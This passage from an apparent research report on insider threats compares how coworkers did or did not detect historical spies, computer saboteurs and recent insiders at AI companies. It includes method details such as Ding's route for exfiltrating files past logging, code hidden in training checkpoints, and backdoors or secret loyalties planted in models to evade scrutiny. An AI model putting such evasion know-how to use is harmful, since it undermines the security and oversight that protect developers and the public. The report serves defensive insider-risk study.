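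This is probably the best example in these cases of a coworker using a baseline. The colleague remembered roughly how much money Ames used to have, so she didn't need to judge his character or spot nervousness. A newer coworker could have seen the same Jaguar and accepted the same explanation.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked mainly on Soviet counterintelligence, spied for Moscow in three separate periods between 1979 and 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) drew on more than 200 interviews, including with his colleagues, family and friends. To his coworkers, Hanssen's private life seemed completely unlike a spy's. He had six children, attended Mass every day and held strong anti-communist views. He did not gamble or have a drinking problem.

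Hanssen's colleagues noticed that he was careless with secrets. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was supposed to be questioning. His colleagues decided they could not trust him with highly sensitive material and quietly tried to limit what he saw. Somebody also told a supervisor, who took no formal action and left no record, and Hanssen kept most of his access. The colleagues had correctly judged him untrustworthy, but they seem to have thought he was indiscreet rather than disloyal.

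Hanssen could also explain away suspicious behaviour. He broke into the FBI's computer system, grew nervous, and then reported the break-in himself as a demonstration of poor security, which nobody questioned. Years later, FBI specialists found that he had tried to install password-cracking software. He told a security manager that he needed it to connect a colour printer, and the FBI took the matter no further. Coworkers with the right technical knowledge might have recognised this explanation as false, but the security manager apparently didn't ask any.

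In August 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told his superiors in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found an unexplained $5,000 in a dresser drawer. A supervisor dismissed his request for an inquiry, according to the Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*. The cash was weak evidence of espionage, but checking it would have taken little effort.

The sources differ on whether Hanssen's money was visible. The inspector general found no ostentatious spending. But Fox News' *U.S. Security Study FBI Fails to Require Money Disclosures by Agents* reports that he paid cash for a large addition to his house, and that a separate review concluded better financial checks could have exposed him earlier. Both accounts may be right, because coworkers can see a colleague's Jaguar but not how he paid a builder.

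Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after it received information that pointed to him as the mole.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes was a much better employee than Ames or Hanssen. She was a leading Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, and two of her siblings worked for the FBI. She was already spying for Cuba when she joined the DIA in 1985. She opposed American policy in Latin America and took almost no money for her spying. She memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home instead of carrying them out, so a coworker watching the door would have seen nothing.

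A colleague became suspicious of Montes anyway. In February 1996, Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by an exile group. The day before, Montes had arranged for American officials to meet a retired admiral who had just returned from Cuba with a warning that this might happen. The timing let Cuba argue afterwards that it had warned the Americans. The colleague also heard that Montes had left the Pentagon early during the crisis that followed. He told a DIA security officer, Scott Carmichael, that she might be under Cuban influence.

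Carmichael interviewed Montes later that year. She had an answer for everything, and he had no evidence of a crime, so he closed the matter. In 2000 he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington and remembered Montes. The few details the FBI had about its suspect fit her, and agents arrested her in September 2001.

The colleague became suspicious because he knew enough about Cuba and the agency's routine to see that the meeting was oddly convenient, whereas her friends could have said only that she was clever and rather private. His report was far too weak to convict anyone in 1996, but it gave Carmichael a name four years later, when evidence arrived from someone else. The files contain nothing comparable from Hanssen's colleagues.

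### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

The closest precedent for a frontier AI company is probably the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. Many of the staff were young, they lived and worked together, and they believed they were building something that could change the world. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on regular meetings where scientists from different groups could discuss one another's problems, although the army would have preferred to keep the groups apart.

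Klaus Fuchs arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 as part of a British team. He was a German refugee and a former member of the German Communist Party, and he had been passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He worked on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives until it detonates. In 1945 he met a courier, Harry Gold, in Santa Fe and gave him a detailed account of the plutonium bomb.

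Fuchs's colleagues saw a quiet, capable bachelor who worked very long hours and babysat for their children. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, later said that Fuchs had contributed greatly to the project. The physicist Richard Feynman often borrowed Fuchs's car to visit his dying wife. By one account, the two men once discussed which of them was more likely to be a spy and agreed on Feynman.

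Fuchs did care about the work and apparently about his friends. In his confession he described keeping his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind, which he called "controlled schizophrenia". His case is evidence against inferring loyalty from warmth or hard work, even when both are sincere.

Fuchs's job also gave him legitimate reasons to know most of what the Soviet Union wanted, so unlike Pollard, he didn't have to request odd documents or linger by a photocopier. The one unusual fact about him was his politics. British security officials had received a report in the 1930s that he was a communist, but it came from Nazi Germany's consulate, and they gave it little weight. Left-wing views were common among refugee scientists, and the Soviet Union was an ally for most of the war.

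Theodore Hall was 18 when he came to Los Alamos from Harvard in early 1944. He began to worry about what would happen if only the United States had atomic weapons. That October, while on leave in New York, he contacted Soviet intelligence, and he later described the implosion design to them. No recruiter had approached him, and he had no debts for anyone to notice. His worry didn't set him apart either. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most revered physicist to visit the laboratory, was urging Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, whereas Hall acted alone and in secret.

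American codebreakers exposed both men by deciphering Soviet wartime cables. Fuchs, then head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, confessed in January 1950, astonishing colleagues who had known him for years. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he admitted nothing. The government never charged him because it did not want to reveal the decrypted cables in court, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

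Historians know of at least two other people at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Gold, Fuchs's courier, led the FBI to the machinist David Greenglass, and informants inside the American Communist Party led it to an engineer, Oscar Seborer. As far as the public record shows, no coworker's report exposed any of the four. If each had independently faced a 50% chance of exposure by colleagues, the chance of all four escaping it would have been about 6% (0.5⁴). Four cases can't establish a rate, and the calculation leaves out anyone the army quietly removed after a coworker complained. But these cases make it hard to believe that a close research community reliably notices its spies.

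Los Alamos is a better model for leaks of training methods and for sabotage than for the theft of model weights. Fuchs and Hall stole ideas, which they could memorize or write on a few sheets of paper. An AI researcher who gave away training methods would be in much the same position. Someone stealing weights has to move an enormous file, which leaves more for colleagues to notice or computer logs to record. A saboteur is more like Fuchs and may need only the access and daily tasks that come with the job.

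### Why some reports worked faster than others

In five of these cases, somebody close to the spy raised the alarm before the arrest. The time that followed varied enormously.

| Spy | Who raised the alarm, and about what | Time until arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Pollard | A coworker, about secret papers leaving the building | About a month |
| Walker | His former wife, about spying she had partly witnessed | About six months |
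| Ames | A coworker, about unexplained wealth | Over four years |
| Montes | A coworker, about her conduct around a crisis | About five years |
| Hanssen | His brother-in-law, about $5,000 in cash | Over ten years |

The two fastest reports described a plainly forbidden act. The other three described something odd that might have had an innocent explanation, and in each case the organisation either accepted one or didn't investigate closely. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the quality of the people handling the reports clearly mattered too. But the pattern makes sense, because a security officer knows what to check after hearing that a secret package has left the building, but not after hearing that an analyst seems too helpful to Cuba.

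These five people relied on a package, a house, a date or a drawer full of money, and none of them caught the spy by seeing through a lie face to face. The students who kept diaries of everyday lies also relied mainly on facts. Spies who had to lie to the people around them generally succeeded. For example, Ames's story about rich in-laws and Hanssen's about a colour printer each satisfied someone whose job was to be suspicious.

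Knowing the spy well helped in some cases but not in others. It helped the colleague who remembered when Ames had no money. But Whitworth's coworkers used what they knew of him to excuse what they saw, and Fuchs's friends had years of evidence that he was kind and diligent. The difference may be that the first colleague knew a specific fact that contradicted Ames's story, while the others had only a good general impression.

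The spies also had little in common as employees. Pollard was late with his work, Ames drank, and most of Hanssen's colleagues disliked him. Montes excelled at her job, and Fuchs was one of the most useful theorists at Los Alamos. A security office that looked first at awkward, indebted or mediocre employees would have reached Pollard, Ames and Hanssen long before Montes or Fuchs.

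## What colleagues noticed in sabotage cases

Coworkers exposed few of the spies in the public record. People who sabotaged their employer's computers usually gave coworkers much more to notice, because many were openly angry before they acted. The best figures come from a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Forty-nine computer saboteurs

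In *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff of American organisations used computer access to harm the organisation or someone in it. They found the cases in news archives, court databases and the Secret Service's fraud investigations, and left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information. They used investigators' reports, court records and interviews to try to answer several hundred questions about each case. The records had gaps, so they calculated each percentage only from the cases where they had an answer.

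Most of the saboteurs (86%) had technical jobs, and system administrators were the largest group. In 92% of cases a specific event triggered the sabotage, most often the loss of their job. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. By the time of the attack, 59% had already left the organisation, so their former colleagues no longer saw them every day.

| Finding | Share of insiders |
|---|---|
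| Held a grievance | 85% |
| Held a grievance about work | about 78% |
| Struck other people as disgruntled | 57% |
| Drew attention by worrying or inappropriate behaviour | 80% |
| Drew the attention of someone at work in this way | about 78% |
| Had plans, intentions or activities that someone else knew about | 31% |
| Had plans, intentions or activities that coworkers knew about | about 20% |
| Threatened harm directly | 20% |

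The figures marked "about" come from multiplying two published percentages. For example, the behaviour occurred in 80% of cases, and someone at work knew about it in 97% of those.

That 80% is weaker evidence that colleagues can detect saboteurs than it looks. The behaviour included lateness, absence, arguments with coworkers and poor work, and a security office would ignore most of it. The study also had no comparison group of difficult employees who never sabotaged anything. In 74% of these cases employers had imposed consequences for the behaviour, but the sabotage still happened. A manager may know that a technician is angry and often late without knowing that he has planted a logic bomb, which is code that does its damage at a set time or after a set event.

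Knowing about an insider's plans is far more useful. Other people knew something about the insider's plans, intentions or activities in 31% of cases, and in 64% of those the people who knew included coworkers. Coworkers therefore knew something in roughly one case in five, or about ten of the 49.

Keeney and colleagues describe a network manager who set up a webcam in his company's computer room, watched his coworkers from home and telephoned them to report what he saw. He also showed one of them a piece of equipment he was going to take. His coworkers put most of this down to his being a "weird tech guy", and they were afraid of losing their jobs if they complained, because the company had recently changed its management and staff. After the company dismissed him, he told a former coworker by telephone that he had hidden ways into the network and would use them to take it down. The coworker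 didn't report the threat. The manager then crashed a server and stopped the company's interstate and foreign business for two and a half days. A vice president first heard about the threat during a conference call for the study.

In most cases, people discovered the sabotage because something had visibly gone wrong. Irregularities in a system or its data revealed 63% of the incidents, and system failures revealed 42%, with some overlap. Only 13% came to light by non-technical means, such as a coworker's observation, and that figure includes insiders who announced what they had done. People outside the security staff noticed 71% of the incidents, but many of them were customers or employees who found that something no longer worked. Computer logs then helped investigators identify 70% of the perpetrators.

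Even so, this looks better for colleagues than the espionage record, where coworkers noticed the documents moving in only a handful of well-known cases.

However, the sample probably contains too many people who were easy to suspect, because prosecutors charged 90% of these insiders and researchers can hardly study the grievances of a saboteur nobody has identified. It also contains too few cases where colleagues succeeded, because a saboteur whom a coworker reports in time may never cause an incident. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

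### Angry saboteurs and careful spies

The contrast with espionage probably has a lot to do with the spy's need to keep his job. A spy who passes on secrets year after year loses access to them if he is fired, so he has good reason to seem normal at work, while a saboteur who has just been fired does not. According to Keeney and colleagues, 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences of their actions might be. In 58% of cases, they had told others beforehand about their negative feelings, their grievances or their wish to do harm, usually out loud.

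Overall percentages can be the same despite this difference. Herbig and Wiskoff's 80% for spies included foreign attachments, which give a coworker no reason to expect harm, while the 80% for saboteurs counts only behaviour that had already bothered someone.

Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, put more weight on what saboteurs and spies have in common. They compared 30 saboteurs, chosen because their files were detailed enough, with nine spies who had used computers in their spying. For each type of crime, they built a system dynamics model, which maps causes that feed back on one another. In one loop, punishment adds to an employee's stress, which leads to more rule-breaking and then more punishment. A third model contained the parts the first two shared. The models describe how these cases unfolded, and Band and colleagues say predictive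 models would need more data.

Concerning behaviour appeared in 27 of the 30 sabotage cases and in all nine espionage cases. This is weak evidence against the idea that spies are harder to notice, because the category is so broad that it would probably cover many loyal employees too. The nine spies included both Ana Montes, a star analyst, and Aldrich Ames, who drank on the job.

The differences between saboteurs and spies fit the contrast better. All but one of the saboteurs had been under significant stress before the attack, compared with six of the nine spies. Saboteurs were also more often disgruntled. Most of them attacked once, while the spies acted repeatedly over a longer period, often with encouragement from a foreign handler. Nine spies are too few to give reliable rates, and the contrast is only a tendency. Someone can be both visibly troubled and secretive, as the FBI believed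 of Bruce Ivins, the army scientist it blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

Band and colleagues describe a "trust trap" in which managers who trust their staff check on them less, and so discover less wrongdoing. The managers take this as a sign that the risk is low and check even less. In 27 of the 28 sabotage cases with enough information, the insider had left technical traces before the attack, such as secret accounts or test runs of a logic bomb, and nobody had found them. This explanation is partly the team's interpretation, since the files did not always show why managers had stopped looking.

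One software developer kept the only copy of a program that his organisation depended on. His managers didn't ask for backups because they thought it would show distrust. A coworker later said that the developer had deliberately made the code hard to understand. When he learned that he was about to be demoted, he wiped his laptop and resigned. Police found an encrypted copy at his home, but he didn't give up the passphrase for another four months.

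Confronting an insider can also make things worse. Band and colleagues describe a 20-year-old system administrator at a government facility who quarrelled with coworkers, made offensive remarks and broke security rules. Managers warned him and then restricted his access. His supervisor drafted a dismissal letter but didn't send it. The administrator broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter, planted a logic bomb and framed the supervisor for it. Colleagues had seen many warning signs and managers had acted on them, but he still had enough access to do harm while they decided what to do. A company that receives a credible report about an engineer should probably restrict the engineer's access before confronting them.

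### The open valve at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the oil from the Doel 4 reactor's steam turbine. The valve was meant for emptying the oil into a reservoir during a fire. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reported that about 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes. The turbine seized and the reactor shut down automatically. The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the reactor was unharmed.

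The saboteur seems to have known the equipment. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, the person turned round the sign that showed the valve's position, so that it still read "closed". BRF put the cost of repairs and lost production at just under €140 million. The plant's operator, Electrabel, did not restart the reactor until 19 December.

The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators concluded the culprit was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, but never established which one. No camera covered the valve, and the badge system did not properly limit workers to the areas their jobs required, so too many people could have done it. A witness described an unknown man in dark clothes with glasses or safety goggles. Investigators also found evidence of other suspicious acts, including locks filled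 with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. They closed the inquiry after about seven years without formally charging anyone, although the magistrate had raised objections against certain people.

Nobody knows the motive either. Investigators looked into terrorism, but no one claimed responsibility. A grudge is plausible. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* reports that disgruntled workers committed many of the known acts of nuclear sabotage, often apparently to send a message to management. But if the person who opened the valve had a grudge, it did not set them apart from everyone else with access clearly enough for investigators to identify them.

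In a book published ten years after the sabotage, the energy expert Alex Polfliet wrote that there had been two attempts to sabotage pumps at the plant in the weeks before the valve was opened, and that a number of workers, reportedly about 60, were dismissed on security grounds in the months afterwards. BRF, reporting on the book, noted that Polfliet had long been active in environmental groups and that the events he described did not prove who had opened the valve. If his account of the pumps is right, staff could have known that there was a saboteur at the plant without knowing whom to suspect.

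The changes at the plant mostly made it harder to act alone and unseen. Electrabel's *Doel 4* lists many more cameras, extra locks on major installations, areas closed to staff, stricter access controls and more security training. *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security* (Regan, 2016) reports that the Belgian regulator also required a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone in specified parts of a plant. Under such a rule, colleagues can still help by witnessing what a person does at a valve, without having to judge his character or notice that he has become bitter.

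Doel 4 is a single case, so it can't show how often saboteurs stay hidden, but it is the kind of case that a study of identified offenders is likely to miss. If the investigators had found an angry technician with a record of arguments, the case would have fitted the American pattern well. Because they found nobody, researchers have no employee whose behaviour they could examine.

### Tampering with AI training

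These cases come from ordinary computer networks and a power station, so we can only infer how the patterns apply to AI training. How well they apply probably depends on whether the insider wants to spoil a model or control it.

An employee who wants to hurt the company might crash training runs, delete saved copies of a model or corrupt its data until it performs badly. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said an intern had interfered with its model training in 2024. Such sabotage would resemble the American cases. The insider would often have a grievance that colleagues knew about, and the damage would show up in crashes or poor test results. Once engineers realised the damage was deliberate, colleagues could help narrow down the suspects.

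Colleagues might take a long time to realise that someone had sabotaged a large training run, because these runs also fail for ordinary reasons, including faulty hardware and mistakes in code. One saboteur in the study by Keeney and colleagues was a well-respected employee who was missing his deadlines. To protect his reputation, he reformatted disks, cut cables and stopped processes on the servers that the company used to test his project, which gave him an excuse for being late. An AI researcher whose project was going badly would have the same motive, and colleagues looking for someone bitter would overlook them.

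An insider who plants a backdoor or a secret loyalty is more like a spy. The model has to pass its tests and go into use, so the insider needs it to work well and needs nobody to look closely at how it was made. That removes the system failures and irregularities that exposed most of the American saboteurs. The engineers at Doel 4 knew within hours that something was badly wrong and soon found the open valve, but a company with a subverted model might have no reason to investigate.

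Sabotage is even harder to detect when its effects are delayed. Another saboteur in the same study altered his employer's main product, communications software, so that it would insert the letter "i" at random places in the data it sent. He set the change to take effect more than six months after he left. To a customer, this would have looked like an ordinary bug. A backdoor in a model could also stay inactive until someone used the trigger, and by then the engineer responsible might have moved to another company.

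AI companies can fairly easily prevent some attacks like those in the American study. In 26% of the cases, the insider got in after leaving because the employer had never disabled his access. Disabling accounts promptly prevents this, but it does nothing about changes, such as a backdoor, that an engineer made before resigning. If the engineer had been angry, former teammates would probably remember it, but nobody would ask them until someone had found the backdoor. Before then, the colleague most likely to catch the tampering is one who reads the change to the data or code and understands it well enough to ask why it is there.

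## How insiders at AI companies have been found out

A few insider cases at AI companies themselves have become public since 2023, most with some account of how the company found out. Only one has gone through a criminal trial, and none is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by the developer's own staff.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics chips run efficiently in the data centres where Google trains its large models. His job let him read confidential material about the hardware, the software that manages it and the models that run on it.

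In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. The secrets concerned Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the theft verdict but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

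The original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), gives the fullest account of how Ding worked. Its details are prosecutors' allegations, and the jury did not rule on all of them. Google had software that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Prosecutors said that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those to a personal Google Cloud account. He allegedly did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Prosecutors cited more than 500 files in the original indictment and more than 1,000 when they expanded the charges in 2025.

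A colleague at the next desk would have seen the Google employee using a note-taking app, but his other activities were easier to notice. In June 2022 the head of a young Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023 and met investors there for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company. He did not tell Google about either company. There is no public record of what his teammates thought about his five-month absence, and they may have had a good explanation for it.

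Google first caught him over a much smaller upload, which he made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. According to the trial evidence, he also downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after signing the statement. As with Hanssen's colour printer, a security office had a real warning and seems to have accepted the suspect's explanation.

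On about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing a month earlier as the chief executive of his own company. Prosecutors did not say who told Google, and it could have been a coworker. Google then locked his laptop, went through his network history and found the uploads, which had begun about 19 months earlier. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

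The records that exposed the main theft had therefore been available for some time, but nobody had a reason to look through them. Ding was also not especially skilful, and a more careful thief might have gone undetected for longer. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Prosecutors alleged that Google's investigators watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China, to make it look as though he was working from his office. Ding's convictions are for taking trade secrets, so they do not settle whether this happened as described. Prosecutors charged only Ding in the indictment and did not claim there that the other employee knew about the files.

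If the allegation is true, somebody at Google knew that Ding was abroad while he was pretending to be at work, and helped him anyway, perhaps thinking of it as a small favour. Ding's pretence was a plain breach of the rules, of the sort that got Pollard arrested within about a month of a coworker's report. The favour also weakened one of Google's technical checks, because the company compared where people scanned their badges with where they logged in.

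### The intern at ByteDance

The ByteDance case is the best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI developer. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project in its commercial technology team. It later told staff that the interference took place in June and July and that the intern had been unhappy with how the team allocated resources. It sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The intern denied the accusations and, according to ByteDance, blamed another intern.

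The size of the damage is also in dispute. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said that its commercial products and its main large language models were unaffected. ByteDance had reasons to play down such a loss, but the people who posted the larger figures offered little evidence for them.

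An anonymous open letter on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently from people close to the team, gave a much more detailed account. It accused the intern of attacking the team's computing cluster for two months and wasting about three months of work by nearly 30 people. He had supposedly altered the team's shared training software, including the settings that control randomness and the way a model learns from its errors, and had stopped other people's experiments at random. He had also allegedly hidden code in checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. In one widely used file format, opening a checkpoint can run code hidden inside it, so colleagues would have set off the attack by loading a file they trusted.

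If the letter is accurate, the intern also attended the meetings where the team tried to work out why its experiments kept failing, and changed his code in response to what he heard. His colleagues would then have spent weeks investigating the failures with the person responsible in the room. They had good reason to look for a bug first, since a team that suspected its own members after every crash would get little work done.

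According to the letter, the company identified the intern through logs and an internal audit. ByteDance publicly described what he had allegedly done but gave little detail on how it traced it to him. So colleagues probably started the search because they did not accept that the failures were normal, and the company then used computer records to identify him. The cases of the American saboteurs were similar, in that something visibly broke and logs then helped to identify the culprit.

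The intern does not seem to have looked like a weak employee, either. That December, his first-author paper on image generation won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. A supervisor would have had good reason to rate his work highly in the spring.

This case is less informative about subversion because the alleged attack made experiments fail, which gave around 30 frustrated people a reason to investigate.

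### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty and the case has not gone to trial, so the following account is based on allegations by the government and the company.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Alfozan had worked for OpenAI since July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had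 no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there.

OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, that its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden listening devices, found the recorder during a sweep of the room. Neither her article nor the Justice Department's account of the discovery mentions a report from a colleague.

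Investigators then traced the device to a suspect. The conference room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, the Associated Press reported in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). After the device was found, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October, that camera allegedly filmed him going in and checking behind the television. At about the same time, he reportedly left a bag containing his wallet, his identification and a second recorder unattended in another room. An ordinary coworker may have found the bag, but by then the company already knew about the first device.

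The government also relies on logged queries. The FBI says that between 24 and 30 September Alfozan used his wife's account with an unnamed chatbot to ask how to build a recorder, install it and encrypt the audio. He allegedly used a workplace productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where the company's leaders met. OpenAI said it had used its own models to understand the device and work out who had planted it.

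Very little of this would have seemed suspicious to a teammate beforehand, since engineers walk past conference rooms and look up meeting rooms every day. Nobody at work could see the questions typed into his wife's account. His colleagues had known him for over a year by then, but the useful evidence was all in footage, in query logs or on the back of a television.

Forlini also describes a weakness in the response. OpenAI said that between the discovery and the arrest it suspended Alfozan's network access, took back his equipment, placed him on leave and restricted his access to parts of the office. She does not give the order of these steps, but any taken before 5 October did not keep him out of the conference room that day. OpenAI coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Leaving a suspect some freedom can produce evidence, as the new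 camera apparently did, but it would be much riskier with somebody who could copy weights.

His motive is unknown. In October, prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A colleague might well have known about these recruitment attempts. But rivals and governments court AI engineers constantly, and a security office that treated every attempt as a warning would have a huge false-alarm rate.

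The suggestion of espionage has since weakened. In October a magistrate judge ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but on 24 November the judge granted him release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer wrote in a motion that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence had no basis for assuming the investigation was over. The trial is due to start in January 2027.

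Three long-term friends of the engineer guaranteed half of his bond, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). They were vouching that he would turn up in court, and they stood to lose a lot of money if he didn't. Their confidence in him is almost no evidence of whether he planted the recorder.

### Leaked weights from Meta and Mistral

Weights have leaked from two well-known developers, but neither blamed one of its own employees. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta did not publicly identify the person. The recipients were spread across many universities and laboratories, so most had no colleagues at Meta who could have noticed anything odd.

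The Mistral leak followed a similar course. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other users noticed that it closely resembled models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. A watermark can help a company recognise its own model or identify which customer's copy leaked, but Mensch did not say whether it had done so here.

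Both leaks came to light quickly because the leakers published the files. If they had quietly sold the weights to one buyer instead, Meta and Mistral might never have known. An insider who leaks a model on principle, so that everyone can have it, reveals the theft by doing so, whereas one working for a state will try to keep the theft secret.

### Lawsuits over departing staff

AI companies also sue people who leave for competitors, and their complaints sometimes explain how they discovered that files had been copied. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged that he copied confidential files to a personal system on 25 July, three days before resigning, and tried to cover his tracks by renaming files and deleting records. xAI said that it found the copying about two weeks after he left, while reviewing logs from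 its security software, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him. OpenAI was not a defendant in that suit.

Colleagues could have known that he was leaving, and perhaps where he was going, but neither fact is suspicious in an industry where people change employers so often. They couldn't easily see a transfer from one computer to another.

Lawsuits like this one give a skewed picture of how insiders are detected. When someone resigns to join a rival, the company has an obvious reason to examine their recent activity, and a judge will want records rather than a teammate's impressions. An insider who copies files and stays in the job may not attract the same scrutiny. Ding, for example, worked at Google for more than seven months after the last of his first series of uploads.

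### What exposed each case

| Case | What exposed it | Time before discovery | Standing of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Log of a late upload, then an outside event (his investor pitch), then older logs | About 19 months | Theft conviction under appeal; badge scanning only alleged |
| Intern, ByteDance | Colleagues saw failed training runs; logs reportedly identified him | Up to about two months | Accusation by the company, denied |
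| Alfozan, OpenAI | Physical search | About two days | Criminal charge, plea of not guilty |
| Former engineer, xAI | Log | About two weeks | Allegation in a civil suit |
| LLaMA, Meta | Outside event (public link) | Not known | Leak confirmed, leaker not publicly identified |
| Miqu, Mistral | Outside event (public upload) | Not known | Confirmed by Mistral |

No public account of the four cases involving a company's own staff credits the discovery to a coworker who grew suspicious of the person. ByteDance comes closest, because colleagues there noticed the harm. But four cases are too few to estimate precisely how often coworkers' suspicions expose insiders. Even if the four were a random sample and such suspicions exposed a third of all insiders at AI companies, there would be about a 20% chance ((2/3)⁴) that none of the four was exposed that way.

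These four accounts are not a random sample. Prosecutors and company lawyers build cases on logs and camera footage, and may leave out the tip that prompted the investigation. A company that gets an engineer to leave after a teammate complains has no reason to announce it. The list also omits people who got jobs under a false identity, such as the North Korean remote workers whom technology firms have hired by mistake, and anyone who copied a model and was never caught. Three of the four accounts come from accusers whose claims no court has yet upheld at trial.

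## Why colleagues who notice something rarely report it

In the public insider cases at AI companies, nobody credits a coworker with reporting a suspicion about the insider. Colleagues may have noticed nothing, or they may have noticed something and kept quiet. The US government has better evidence on this, because it has long required people with access to secrets to report one another. The Defense Department has required this of supervisors since at least 1979 and of coworkers since 1987.

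In their 2003 study for the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research unit of that department, Wood and Marshall-Mies examined how well the duty worked. They interviewed 45 security officers and other managers at 20 federal agencies, held focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees, and reviewed earlier data. None of the agencies kept figures on how often people reported, but the managers broadly agreed that employees most often reported their own problems, frequently just before a periodic reinvestigation (a background check repeated at fixed intervals). Supervisors reported others less often, and coworkers hardly ever did.

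### What coworkers tell investigators

In a reinvestigation, coworkers don't have to come forward, because an investigator asks them about the person. Wood and Marshall-Mies summarise a study in which clearance officials read a random sample of 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of interview produced anything relevant to the person's clearance.

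| Person interviewed | Defense Department | Office of Personnel Management | CIA | National Reconnaissance Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coworkers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Supervisors | 3% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| References the employee named | 1% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Neighbours | under 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Former spouses | 16% | 24% | 29% | 29% |

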